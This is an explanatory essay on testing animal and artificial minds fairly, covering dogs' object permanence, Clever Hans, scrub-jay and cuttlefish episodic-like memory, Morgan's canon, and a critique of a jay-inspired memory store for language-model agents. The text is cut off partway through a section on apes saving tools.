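# Testing animal and artificial minds by behaviour suited to how they work

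## Why a test built for one kind of mind can mislead about another

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species, and now artificial systems, take in, store and use information. It draws on psychology, ecology, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, and its animal subjects range from chimpanzees and crows to cuttlefish and bumblebees. These animals can't explain how they solved a problem, so researchers arrange a situation, record what the animal does, and infer the process behind the behaviour. This inference is hard because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, it is one of the field's main challenges.

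Researchers have recently begun to give psychological tests to artificial intelligence as well. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for people can lead researchers to credit these systems with capacities they lack, or to miss capacities they have. People who study animals have made both mistakes. They credited a horse with arithmetic it could not do and, at least in the usual telling, overlooked what dogs searching for hidden food could do.

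### Dogs and hidden objects

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children develop what he called object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when they cannot see it. In his easier test, visible displacement, the experimenter puts a toy into one of several opaque containers while the child watches. Children search in the right place by about 12 months. In the harder test, invisible displacement, the experimenter puts the toy in a small container, carries it behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows the child the empty container. To find the toy, the child has to infer that it is behind the screen, which children cannot do until about the age of two.

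Dogs do well on the first test and worse on the second. According to the review *In what sense are dogs special?*, early experiments credited adult dogs with the highest stage on Piaget's scale. Experiments published in 2004 and 2007 then examined other cues, such as the final position of the empty container and the position of the experimenter, and the researchers concluded that dogs had been relying on learned associations and had no mental picture of the vanished object. Another team later found that using a container made dogs perform worse even if they could see the food go into its hiding place. The review treats this only as a possible reason for the failures. Voudouris and colleagues simplify this history into an example of a bad test, saying that early studies concluded that dogs lack object permanence and that later work found the dogs were following the container instead of the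 food.

A less conventional task shows how much the procedure can matter. The experimenters fixed a box to each end of a long beam, put a bowl of food in one box while the dog watched, and turned the beam. After a half turn, dogs chose the correct box on only 34% of trials, worse than chance. After a quarter turn, they chose it on 82%. When a barrier hid the quarter turn, they fell to about chance, so smell was not guiding them. Dogs that walked in a half circle around a stationary beam scored 81%. The half turn probably misled dogs because it left the scene looking exactly as it had before, with an empty box where the full one had been.

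Experts still disagree about whether dogs can follow an invisible displacement, in which an object is moved while hidden. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, hold that they can. They add as evidence that dogs look longer at a screen that seems to pass through a solid object than at one that does not. *In what sense are dogs special?* cites a survey of many species that found convincing evidence only in great apes that they could follow invisible displacements.

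Competence is the underlying capacity, here the ability to keep track of an object that has moved out of sight. Performance is what the subject does on a particular test. An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the competence it is meant to measure. The container task requires a dog to ignore an object that held food a moment ago, and the half turn requires it to overrule its memory of a place. A dog could have the competence and still fail either test because of these auxiliary demands.

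Human designers can easily overlook such demands. Tsiourti's thesis on how dogs search, *Food vs. Toy* (2023), describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to choose the smaller of two amounts to receive the larger. With food in front of them, they could not restrain themselves. When the experimenter replaced the food with Arabic numerals, they chose correctly. The rule was the same both times, so the failure with food is poor evidence that chimpanzees cannot grasp it. In a species-fair test, the researcher adjusts the task to the subject's senses, motives and ways of responding, so that failure is evidence about the capacity itself.

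### Clever Hans

Passing a test can be as misleading as failing one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case of Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out answers with his hoof. He appeared to do sums, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected the trainer of a hoax, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine.

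The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied two conditions that should make no difference to a horse that can count. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and he failed again when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been tapping until the questioner reacted to the right number with a small, involuntary movement of the face or head. Pfungst kept giving these signals even when he knew about them and tried to suppress them. The earlier check, removing the trainer, had ruled out fraud by one man but not the possibility that every questioner was giving the answer away.

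Voudouris and colleagues see a modern parallel in image recognition. Neural networks learned to name the objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people. But when researchers altered the photographs in ways no person could notice, the networks' accuracy collapsed. The networks had relied largely on surface features such as texture.

The people who believed Hans could do arithmetic showed anthropomorphic bias, which means crediting a nonhuman subject with human capacities without enough evidence. People do this easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of three moving shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes as doing things like fighting or chasing. Mitchell gives the example of a photograph of a monkey with what looks like a happy smile, an expression that signifies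 terror in monkeys.

Anthropocentric bias is the reverse mistake of denying that a nonhuman subject has a capacity because it does not show that capacity in the human way. Concluding from the container task alone that dogs cannot track hidden objects could be an example. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people make the bias worse by overrating their own reasoning, and so hold animals to a standard that humans do not meet either. A version of this bias also affects how people judge artificial intelligence. Alan Turing's test judged machines by whether they could pass for human. A *Science* article summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) argues that this concern with human likeness still shapes discussion of advanced AI, long after researchers dropped the test.

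### Other senses, other motives

Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, made up of the things it can sense and act upon. This idea gave researchers a way to think about what a test is like for the animal taking it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a plant until it detects a substance in the sweat of mammals, then lets go and uses warmth and touch to find a patch of skin. It does not sense most of what a person would notice in the same meadow.

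Dogs can taste sweetness, but *In what sense are dogs special?* reports that cats cannot, and neither can any other member of the cat family that researchers have tested. A learning experiment that used sugar as the reward would therefore make cats look stupid.

Swapping the sugar for meat would help, but it would not make a cat and a dog equally keen, and no one can measure how keen each is on a common scale. A keener animal is also not always a better subject. In one experiment that Tsiourti reviews, dogs solved a problem better when working for food than for a toy they could exchange for food. In another, where they had to find the right hiding place, they did better for a toy.

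The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a way around this in the 1960s. An experimenter cannot make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but can test fish at many levels of hunger, with large and small rewards and with different kinds of stimuli. If the fish fail under all of these conditions, hunger, reward and stimuli are unlikely to explain the failure. Bitterman called this method control by systematic variation. In one of his tests, repeated reversal, an animal learns which of two options is rewarded, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches the rewarded option. Rats adapt faster as the switches continue. Fish in Bitterman's early experiments did not, and he took this as a real difference between the species.

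Later experiments with other training conditions did find improvement in fish. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail used results like this to argue that any failure might be due to a condition nobody had yet thought to vary. He concluded that psychologists should assume, until someone proved otherwise, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence.

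Macphail was right that the list of conditions that might explain a failure has no end, but that doesn't make equal intelligence the natural starting assumption. In statistics, the design of the experiment justifies treating "no effect" as the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that rival theories about minds have no such justification, and that preferring one of them requires separate reasons. A failure that persists across widely varied procedures is still better evidence than a failure under one procedure. How much better depends on how plausible the remaining alternative explanations are.

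### Associative learning and Morgan's canon

Researchers most often try to rule out associative learning as an explanation. This is learning through changes in the strength of links between stimuli, actions and rewards. In a standard example from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, his dog once lifted the latch of a gate with its head by accident and got out. *Morgan's Canon*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how this accident eventually became a learned way of opening the gate. Each success strengthened the link between lifting the latch and getting out. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might well have thought that the dog understood latches.

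Accounts of this sort can explain a wide range of behaviour, even that of the dogs that followed the turning beam. Those dogs had learned to connect the bowl with food, and then saw the bowl go into a box. If that made the box attractive too, a dog only had to keep watching the box and walk to it.

Morgan proposed that when more than one explanation of an animal's behaviour is plausible, psychologists should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" mental faculties. This rule, now known as Morgan's canon, has had great influence, and the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick observes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that it still has a significant hold on the field despite a long list of critics.

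One complaint about the canon is that nobody has given "higher" and "lower" a clear meaning. Writers have used the terms to contrast conscious with unconscious processes, conceptual with sensory ones, and several other pairs. Many defend the canon as a preference for simplicity, but explanations can be simple in different respects. In experiments on whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, a sceptic can explain each result by a simple learned rule about behaviour. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied that the sceptic needs a new rule for every experiment, while an understanding of other minds would explain all the results. The canon does not settle which explanation is simpler.

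The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the more basic objection that simplicity is a reason to believe something only against particular background assumptions, so an argument from simplicity that works in one problem may have no force in another. Sober also treats wrongly denying an ability as an error, as well as wrongly granting one. Fitzpatrick accordingly rejects any "blanket bias" towards lower explanations. Such a bias can also be circular. Some researchers favour associative explanations because associative learning is so widespread among animals, but if they also choose those explanations whenever another fits the evidence equally well, associative learning will look more widespread than it is.

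Morgan himself might have accepted some of this. On one historical reading, he rejected simplicity as a criterion and reasoned that higher faculties should be rarer because they evolve out of lower ones. That argument depends on evidence about evolution, which may be stronger for some species or abilities than for others. It gives researchers reason to take association seriously in every case, but does not establish that association is the right explanation in any of them. Association may also be part of the answer, since an animal could learn about causes by association and then combine what it has learned in a more elaborate way.

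### Signatures instead of scores

Ruling out rival explanations one at a time is slow, and Mitchell gives an example from research on human infants. In 2007 psychologists showed babies a puppet struggling to climb a hill. In some scenes one character pushed it up, and in others a different character pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, which happened only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer. The original team responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no significant preference for the helper.

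Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, think that part of the problem is asking only whether a subject succeeds, because too many processes can lead to success. They prefer to look for signatures, which are patterns of successes, errors and limits that some explanations of a behaviour predict and others do not. A theory then has to account for the mistakes as well as the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from human psychology, a computer model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reproduces people's illusions and biases as well as their correct judgements, which makes it much more credible than a model that was merely accurate.

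*Distinguishing logic from association in the solution of an invisible displacement task* (Watson, Gergely and colleagues, 2001) compared dogs with children, and Tsiourti later ran a version with dogs alone. The dog sees a reward in a container, the container passes behind three screens, and the dog is then shown that the container is empty. The dog's speed as it searches matters more than whether it finds the reward. If it reasons by exclusion, finding nothing behind two screens should make it certain that the reward is behind the third, and it should speed up. If it relies on association, each failure should weaken its expectation, and it should slow down. Tsiourti's dogs slowed down, whether they were looking for food or a toy.

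Counting successes alone would not have revealed this, because a dog of either kind eventually reaches the third screen. The result concerns how dogs reason during a search. It doesn't show whether they remember the hidden object, though Tsiourti takes it as established that they do.

In a similar study of artificial systems, Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing and must apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. When the models did, they stated it about 70% of the time, and their other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples in a way the designers had not intended. Scoring only the grids would have missed this difference, although stated rules are imperfect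 evidence because a model may not have used the rule it gives.

### Language models as subjects

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Characters that often occur together tend to form a single token, so a model may receive "100" as one token rather than three digits. Voudouris and colleagues use this to explain why language models had trouble adding large numbers. People add large numbers by lining up the digits in columns, but the models' tokens did not line up in this way. When researchers reduced the problem by changing how the numbers were split, accuracy rose sharply, which suggests that the errors were partly due to how the models received the numbers.

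In training, the network adjusts its internal settings to better predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The training text is the nearest thing a model has to past experience, and it may contain the test, a problem that animal researchers rarely face. Published experiments and their answers are often online, and even if a particular question is not in the training text, many similar ones may be. Researchers therefore invent new versions. Mitchell and Martha Lewis took puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rewrote them with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse, which suggests that the models' success had depended partly on familiar material.

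Once training is over, using a model does not normally change its settings. Besides those settings, the model can draw only on its context, which is the text it is processing, including the conversation so far and whatever it has already written. Nothing carries over to a new conversation unless someone puts it in. The same model can therefore take a test thousands of times without practice effects, which no animal can do. Its answers may still vary, because most systems pick each token partly at random.

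The prompt is the text a researcher gives the model. It may include instructions and worked examples as well as the question, and together these serve the same purpose as the apparatus and warm-up trials in an animal experiment. A badly worded prompt adds an auxiliary demand, and so does a lack of examples if the human volunteers had some to practise on. One comparison of people and language models on grammar got their ranking backwards for roughly this reason.

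## Memory: scrub jays that recover food before it spoils

People can know that nuts keep longer than worms without remembering when they learned it. Psychologists call such general knowledge semantic memory, and they call memory of particular events in one's own past episodic memory. Brain damage can destroy one and largely spare the other. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. Episodic memory depends on this brain structure. He can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds.

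Researchers usually study episodic memory in people by asking them what they remember. Animals can't answer, and they may act as if they remember an event when they don't. A rat that presses the left lever for water and the right one for food knows what is where, but it may have learned this over many presses without remembering any particular press. *Episodic memory in animals?* gives this example and concludes that the hard part is demonstrating memory of when something happened.

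### The 1998 experiment

Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. This makes them good subjects for a memory test. They hide food without training, each hiding is a separate event with its own place and time, and an experimenter can control the food, the place and the delay. The jays also have a reason to keep track of time, because they store both nuts, which keep, and insects, which can rot quickly in the heat of central California.

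In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) gave hand-raised jays peanuts and wax worms (moth larvae). Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts. The birds hid the food in ice-cube trays filled with sand, and the experimenters put a different Lego structure around each tray so the birds could tell the trays apart.

In each trial a jay hid either worms or peanuts in one half of a tray while a clear cover closed off the other half. It hid the other food in the other half 120 hours later, and after another 4 hours it could search both halves. Worms hidden second had been in the tray for 4 hours and were still fresh, while worms hidden first had been there for 124 hours and had rotted. A jay that remembered what it had hidden, where and how long ago should look for the worms when they were fresh and the peanuts when the worms had rotted.

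The birds in the "Degrade" group had already learned that worms rot. Before the test, the experimenters took out all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not see or smell the food. In the test, 80% of them went first to the worm side when the worms would have been 4 hours old, and all of them went first to the peanut side when the worms would have been 124 hours old.

The design also ruled out other explanations. Each trial used a new tray, so a jay could not succeed by returning to a spot where it had found food before. The experimenters varied which side held the worms, in case the birds favoured one side. The person who recorded the searches did not know how the bird had stored its food, and so could not score doubtful movements in favour of the hypothesis.

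In the most important control, the "Replenish" group, the experimenters replaced the old worms with fresh ones just before recovery, so the birds never learned that worms rot. All of these birds went to the worm side first after both delays. Jays evidently do not avoid old worms by instinct, and they can still remember where the worms are after 124 hours. In another group, the worms disappeared during the long delay, as if stolen. After that delay, 29% of these birds went to the peanut side first.

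The groups were small, and Clayton and Dickinson excluded six of their 23 birds for failing to store both foods. The Degrade birds could also have chosen correctly after both delays by simply searching whichever side they had filled more recently. Their earlier training gave them little reason to adopt this rule, since they had hidden the two foods one straight after the other. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, later experiments showed that the jays were not relying on how familiar the trays were.

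### Conscious recollection and fading memories

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the idea of episodic memory in 1972. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, he first defined it as memory for the time and place of a unique event, and later added that the person must consciously re-experience the event. The jays' behaviour fits the first definition but cannot show whether they have this conscious experience. Clayton and Dickinson therefore used the term "episodic-like" for memory of what happened, where and when that is shown in behaviour, without claiming that the animal consciously recollects the event.

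Tulving is right that the experiment does not show whether jays consciously recollect the past, and no later work has settled the question. Davies and Clayton write that there is still no widely accepted sign of consciousness in animals without language. But this is not evidence that jays lack conscious recollection. If only a spoken report counts as evidence, every animal will fail the test, whatever it remembers.

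The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis doubted that animals can mentally revisit the past or anticipate future needs. Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson (2003), in *Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?*, responded by citing the evidence on memory and signs that jays adjust how they store food in anticipation of later needs.

Suddendorf and Corballis also offered a simpler explanation of the 1998 result. Jays like worms, so they may form a strong memory of where the worms are, which then fades. After a long delay, a jay would no longer know where the worms were and would search elsewhere, which in a two-sided tray means the peanut side.

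Fading memory is a hard way to explain the Replenish birds, since they still went first to the worms after 124 hours. They did search the worm side less than after the short delay, so their memory may have faded a little. *Why might animals remember?* reports stronger evidence from a later experiment by de Kort and colleagues, which showed that jays can learn to look for worms after a long delay but not after a short one. If their memory were simply fading, they should have done worst after the long delay, yet that is when they succeeded. Jays also change where they search if they discover, after hiding food, that it rots at an unexpected rate.

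These results don't rule out a subtler version of the fading account. A jay might learn to treat a faint memory of worms as a sign that they have rotted, or ripened. It would then be using the strength of its memory to gauge elapsed time, but it would not be recalling a dated event.

In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) used data from 2013 and 2014 to test the fading account more directly. They gave the jays four trays. In the same session, the birds hid worms in one tray and pine nuts in another, and they could not touch the other two until the recovery test. If jays forget where the worms are, their searches after a long delay should spread over all four trays, whereas if they remember, they should go to the nuts.

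Eleven jays started, but only four completed tests at both delays. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worm tray. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to trays in which they had hidden nothing. Another four birds took only the 76-hour test. Of all eight birds tested after 76 hours, three went first to the nuts, two to the worms and three to an unused tray, which looks more like forgetting than memory.

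Other measures were more favourable. Over the full 20 minutes, the jays searched most in the worm tray after the short delay and most in the nut tray after the long one, but this change was not statistically significant. In the first three minutes, searches of the nut tray rose after the long delay, while searches of the unused trays did not. The researchers also separated precise pokes of the beak from broad sideways swipes, reasoning that a jay pokes when it is after a particular item. Pokes varied significantly with tray and delay, mainly because the birds concentrated on the worm tray after the short delay.

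Worsfold and colleagues conclude that their results add confidence to the earlier findings, but four birds cannot add much. With a sample that small, one of their statistical tests could not have reached the usual threshold for significance however strong the effect was. The evidence against simple fading still comes mainly from the Replenish birds and the jays that learned to wait for their worms.

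### Cuttlefish and octopuses

Cuttlefish are relatives of octopuses and squid, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago. They have no hippocampus and do not hide food for later, so the jay experiment would be useless for testing them. But they have to hunt efficiently because, according to National Geographic's *Cuttlefish Remember What, Where and When They Ate*, they spend more than 95% of their time hiding from predators.

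Jozet-Alves, Bertin and Clayton (2013), in *Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish*, used foods that were replenished after different delays instead of food that spoiled. Crab, the less preferred food, was available again after one hour, and shrimp after three. A cuttlefish ate at a spot marked by a visual cue and got another chance to feed one or three hours later. The two foods were in new places each day, so the cuttlefish had to remember that day's meal. The animals usually chose the crab location after one hour and the shrimp location after three. National Geographic reports that the study tested only three cuttlefish, though all three behaved the same way.

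Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, repeated the test with six young adults and six animals close to the end of their two-year lives, using live shrimp and pieces of prawn. They put food in the water only after the cuttlefish had chosen, so the animals could not find it by sight or smell. The old animals chose correctly as often as the young ones. They also reached the passing standard of eight correct choices out of ten sooner, though six animals per group are too few to show that old cuttlefish are really better. The apparent lack of decline was unexpected because episodic memory declines with age in people, and its counterpart seems to decline in mice.

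Octopuses did poorly on a similar task. Poncet, Desnous and colleagues (2022), in *Unruly octopuses are the rule*, hid the food in opaque pots and first trained seven octopuses on how soon each food returned. Only one learned this, and it then passed the memory test in 21 trials. The others tended to use simpler strategies, such as going back to a pot that had held food the day before. Since they never reached the memory test, their failure is little evidence about their memory. Chimpanzees have also failed a what-where-when task, and Davies and Clayton note that people sometimes have too. Since people have episodic memory, such a task must also require other abilities.

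Davies and Clayton also point out that most studies of other species test only part of what the jay experiments tested. Clayton and her colleagues wanted evidence that an animal remembers what, where and when, that these form a single memory, and that the animal can use that memory flexibly, for example by combining it with something it learns later. There is little evidence of the last two in other species.

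### Asking rats an unexpected question

Training creates a different problem, because an animal that expects a test can prepare for it. While eating its first meal, a trained cuttlefish could plan to go to the crab place if the next chance to eat comes soon and to the shrimp place if it comes late. It could then follow this plan without recalling the meal. *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat* (Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary human recollection. People can often say what they had for breakfast yesterday, although they had no reason to memorise it.

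Jonathon Crystal and two colleagues, Zhou and Hohmann, had earlier tested rats' memory with an unexpected question. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes how they trained rats on two separate tasks in the same apparatus. In one, the rats looked for food in a maze with five arms. In the other, a rat went down an arm that might or might not contain food, then turned left or right to report whether it had found any. In the test, the rats searched the five-arm maze as usual and were then offered the choice between left and right. They had no warning that they would have to report on that search, but they could do so accurately.

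This result is difficult to explain as planning. Davies and Clayton add that rats with damage to the hippocampus fail this kind of test, which fits the evidence from humans. The test's main weakness is that the question came immediately after the search, so the rats may not have needed long-term memory. It is also hard to repeat with the same rat, because a rat that is surprised by the question often enough will come to expect it.

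### A memory store with a decay rule

A simple artificial system can reproduce the cuttlefish result. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (Kandimalla, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated cuttlefish with a table that holds one number for each combination of food, hour and place. Each number starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards any reward received. A shrimp is worth 4 points, so the first shrimp raises its number to 0.4 and the second to 0.76. Once shrimp appeared only in the third hour, the simulated animal learned to go for crab in the earlier hours and shrimp in the third.

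The simulated food, however, stayed in the same two places for all 100 days, whereas the real cuttlefish faced new places every day. The table also holds running averages instead of records of single meals. The simulation is closer to another task that Schnell's team gave their animals, in which the right place depended only on the time of day and the rule never changed. They classed that task as a test of general knowledge.

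Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, used the jays as a model for solving a practical problem. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, sometimes across weeks of separate sessions. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so developers add a memory store, a database of notes from which software retrieves a few when they seem relevant. Some notes go out of date much faster than others. The researchers' store, ScrubJay-MEM, gives each note its own rate of decay:

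U = V × e^(−π × t/τ)

Here U is the note's current usefulness, V is its starting value, and t is the time since the system saved it. The perishability π runs from near 0 for lasting facts to 1 for fleeting ones, and τ is how long the note should stay useful. A language model sets π and τ when the system saves the note. If that fails, the system uses a fixed list of keywords to set them.

Suppose the store holds the notes "Maya is working from the library today" and "Maya is a nurse", each with a starting value of 1. The keyword list assigns the first note a π of 0.9 and a τ of 2 hours because it contains the word "today". Its usefulness falls to e^(−1.8), or about 0.17, after 4 hours and is practically zero after 124. The second note is classed as a general fact, with a π of about 0.1 and a τ of 45 days, so its usefulness is still above 0.99 after 4 hours and about 0.99 after 124. When a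 question arrives, the store combines each note's usefulness with measures of how well the note matches the question and its context, and of the note's links to other notes.

To evaluate the store, Bhandari and colleagues built the Temporal Generalization Test. It has 1,320 questions about invented people, asked after five different delays, which the test measures in sessions. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the right fact and also judges correctly whether that fact is still valid. The researchers describe two of the delays as "unseen", and their main score concerns one of these, 8 to 12 sessions. It compares accuracy there with accuracy at the delays on either side:

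gap = accuracy at 3–5 sessions + accuracy at 20–25 sessions − 2 × accuracy at 8–12 sessions

ScrubJay-MEM's gap score was +0.108, and it fell to +0.019 when the researchers removed the decay rule. They conclude that the system can handle an unseen delay because it gives different kinds of notes different decay rates.

| System | Fully correct answers | Correct about validity | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
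| Random control | 28.6% | 84.1% | +0.071 |
| Language model without the notes | 44.4% | 95.2% | +0.181 |
| Keyword search | 35.2% | 77.7% | +0.039 |
| Language model given notes and their ages | 67.2% | 90.7% | −0.018 |
| ScrubJay-MEM without decay | 35.8% | 82.3% | +0.019 |
| ScrubJay-MEM | 37.1% | 82.3% | +0.108 |

The gap score does not support this conclusion. Under the printed formula, a positive score means that accuracy at the unseen delay was lower than at its neighbours. If a system got 40% right at both neighbouring delays, a gap of +0.108 would mean 34.6% at the unseen one. Bhandari and colleagues interpret positive scores as good and describe ScrubJay-MEM's accuracy as changing smoothly across the delays, so the formula may have the wrong sign.

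Even on the researchers' reading, a language model that could not see the notes scored highest. They dismiss this as a side effect of its low accuracy, since it got only 44.4% of the facts right. But ScrubJay-MEM got 39.8% right, so the same explanation could apply to its score. The random control's score of +0.071 is also more than halfway between the scores with and without decay, and the results come from a single run.

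The decay rule did not change how often ScrubJay-MEM judged validity correctly, and the random control was correct slightly more often. The designers calculated that treating every note as still valid would earn 63.6% on the combined measure, far above ScrubJay-MEM's 37.1%. The best system on the combined measure was a language model given the notes, their ages and instructions about which kinds of facts go out of date.

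On an existing test about the order of events in long stories, ScrubJay-MEM did best when a small language model wrote the answers, scoring 61.6 against 58.9 for the next system. With a larger model, an ordinary search by similarity of meaning beat it, 78.7 to 72.8. ScrubJay-MEM also lost on tasks in which new facts replace old ones, scoring 7.6 against 22.4 on one of them. Bhandari and colleagues explain that those tasks require the old facts to stay visible, but the decay rule hides them.

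The test mostly measures a rule that the designers wrote. A language model does use some general knowledge to classify a fact such as someone's location today as short-lived. But people chose the shape of the decay curve, and ScrubJay-MEM answers a question by returning the top-ranked note, without using a language model. The "unseen" delay is also not new in the way it would be for a jay, because the decay rates were not learned from practice at the other delays. The test also sorts its facts into classes with perishability ranges close to those built into the store. The ablation shows that the rule affects the gap score, but it cannot show that the system learned how long facts last.

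The jay experiment dealt with this problem by including the Replenish group. Those birds had the same foods and delays as the Degrade birds but a different history with worms, and they searched differently. An equivalent test would put the same notes into two simulated worlds, one where people change location every few hours and one where they stay in one place for months, and see whether the store came to treat the notes differently. ScrubJay-MEM has a procedure for revising its decay rates when new information arrives, but Bhandari and colleagues did not test it separately.

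## Planning: animals that prepare for a need they do not yet have

An animal plans, in the sense used here, if it acts now because of what it expects to need later. Other processes can produce the same behaviour. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn and eats them in winter may not have expected to need them, because storing food may be instinctive. Jays have such a strong urge to store things that they hide stones when they have no suitable food. An action may also be a habit, as in William James's story of a man who goes up to his bedroom to change for dinner and gets into bed instead. Or the animal may be acting on a need it already has, like a hungry rat running towards food it cannot see yet.

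People can shop for tomorrow's breakfast when they are full from dinner. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, no other animal can act for a future need it does not currently feel. The hypothesis also matters for memory. Davies and Clayton note that amnesic patients who cannot remember their past cannot think about their future either, so an animal that remembers events might also be able to anticipate them.

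### Where jays store their breakfast

Caroline Raby and three colleagues, including Clayton and Dickinson, tested the hypothesis on western scrub jays in 2007. On six consecutive days, each jay spent two hours in one of two compartments, only one of which ever had food, and could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, the researchers gave each jay pine nuts and let it store them in both compartments for the first time. The science journalist Susan Milius reported that the eight jays could eat their fill and put most of the nuts they stored in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

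In a second experiment, the jays received peanuts in one compartment in the mornings and kibble in the other. When they could store both foods, they put more peanuts in the kibble compartment and more kibble in the peanut compartment.

These results are hard to explain as a rewarded habit, because Raby's jays had only one chance to store food and so could not have learned from the results of storing it. With repeated chances, a jay that stores food, finds it useful the next day and then stores more in the same place may be repeating what worked.

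The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested instead that jays may tend to store a food wherever they have seen little of it, which would spread their supplies and limit what a thief could take from any one place. Such a jay would fill the empty compartment without expecting to be hungry there. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, call this compensatory caching and tried to distinguish it from planning.

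The experiment used three compartments and two foods. A jay visited the compartments in the repeating order A, B, C over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird that started with peanuts in A found peanuts there on days 1 and 7 and macadamias on day 4. If the pattern continued, A would contain macadamias on day 10. A planning jay should store peanuts there, because they would otherwise be missing. A jay that compensates for past shortages should store macadamias there, because it had seen them less often there.

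The six Eurasian jays in this experiment did neither. Two of them stored one item or none. When Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of the birds' choices, a model in which the compartment made no difference received a probability of 0.997. They then simplified the task by alternating one food with an empty bowl, and again tested six jays. A model in which the compartment made no difference was again the best, with a probability of 0.72, while compensatory caching received 0.16 and planning 0.002. One bird, for example, stored nine, eight and eight items in the three compartments.

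This is weak evidence that jays cannot plan. Each bird had only one test per experiment, its visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, and it had to track two cycles of different lengths. Raby's jays only had to learn that one room never had breakfast. Amodio and colleagues also tested a different species. But they did not rule out compensatory caching in scrub jays, and *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the original result did not replicate in Canada jays.

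Other experiments test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by feeding a jay one food until it loses interest in it. Both scrub jays and Eurasian jays still stored that food if it was the one they would lack later. But the birds had several chances to store and recover food. As Amodio and colleagues point out, a bird that finds a useful store may remember how it made the store and do the same next time. This requires a good memory for past events but no thought of future ones. A sceptic can therefore explain all the evidence, but only by using compensatory caching for Raby's results and this kind of learning for the others.

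### Apes and ravens that save tools

Jays specialise in storing food, and they could have evolved rules for that one job. Many researchers therefore prefer tasks that the animal would never meet in the wild. The best known is the spoon test, named after a story retold by Tulving. A girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the test if it picks up a tool in one place and keeps it for a problem it will face later.

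Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported the first major test of this kind in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get fruit from an apparatus with a tool. Then they blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. If it returned with a suitable tool, it could get the fruit.

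The apes returned with a suitable tool more often than chance would predict, but individuals differed greatly. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that they did so and quickly got their treat about 30% of the time. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Only Dokana and a bonobo named Kuno were tested with a 14-hour delay. Dokana brought back the right tool seven times, and Kuno succeeded in eight of 12 attempts.

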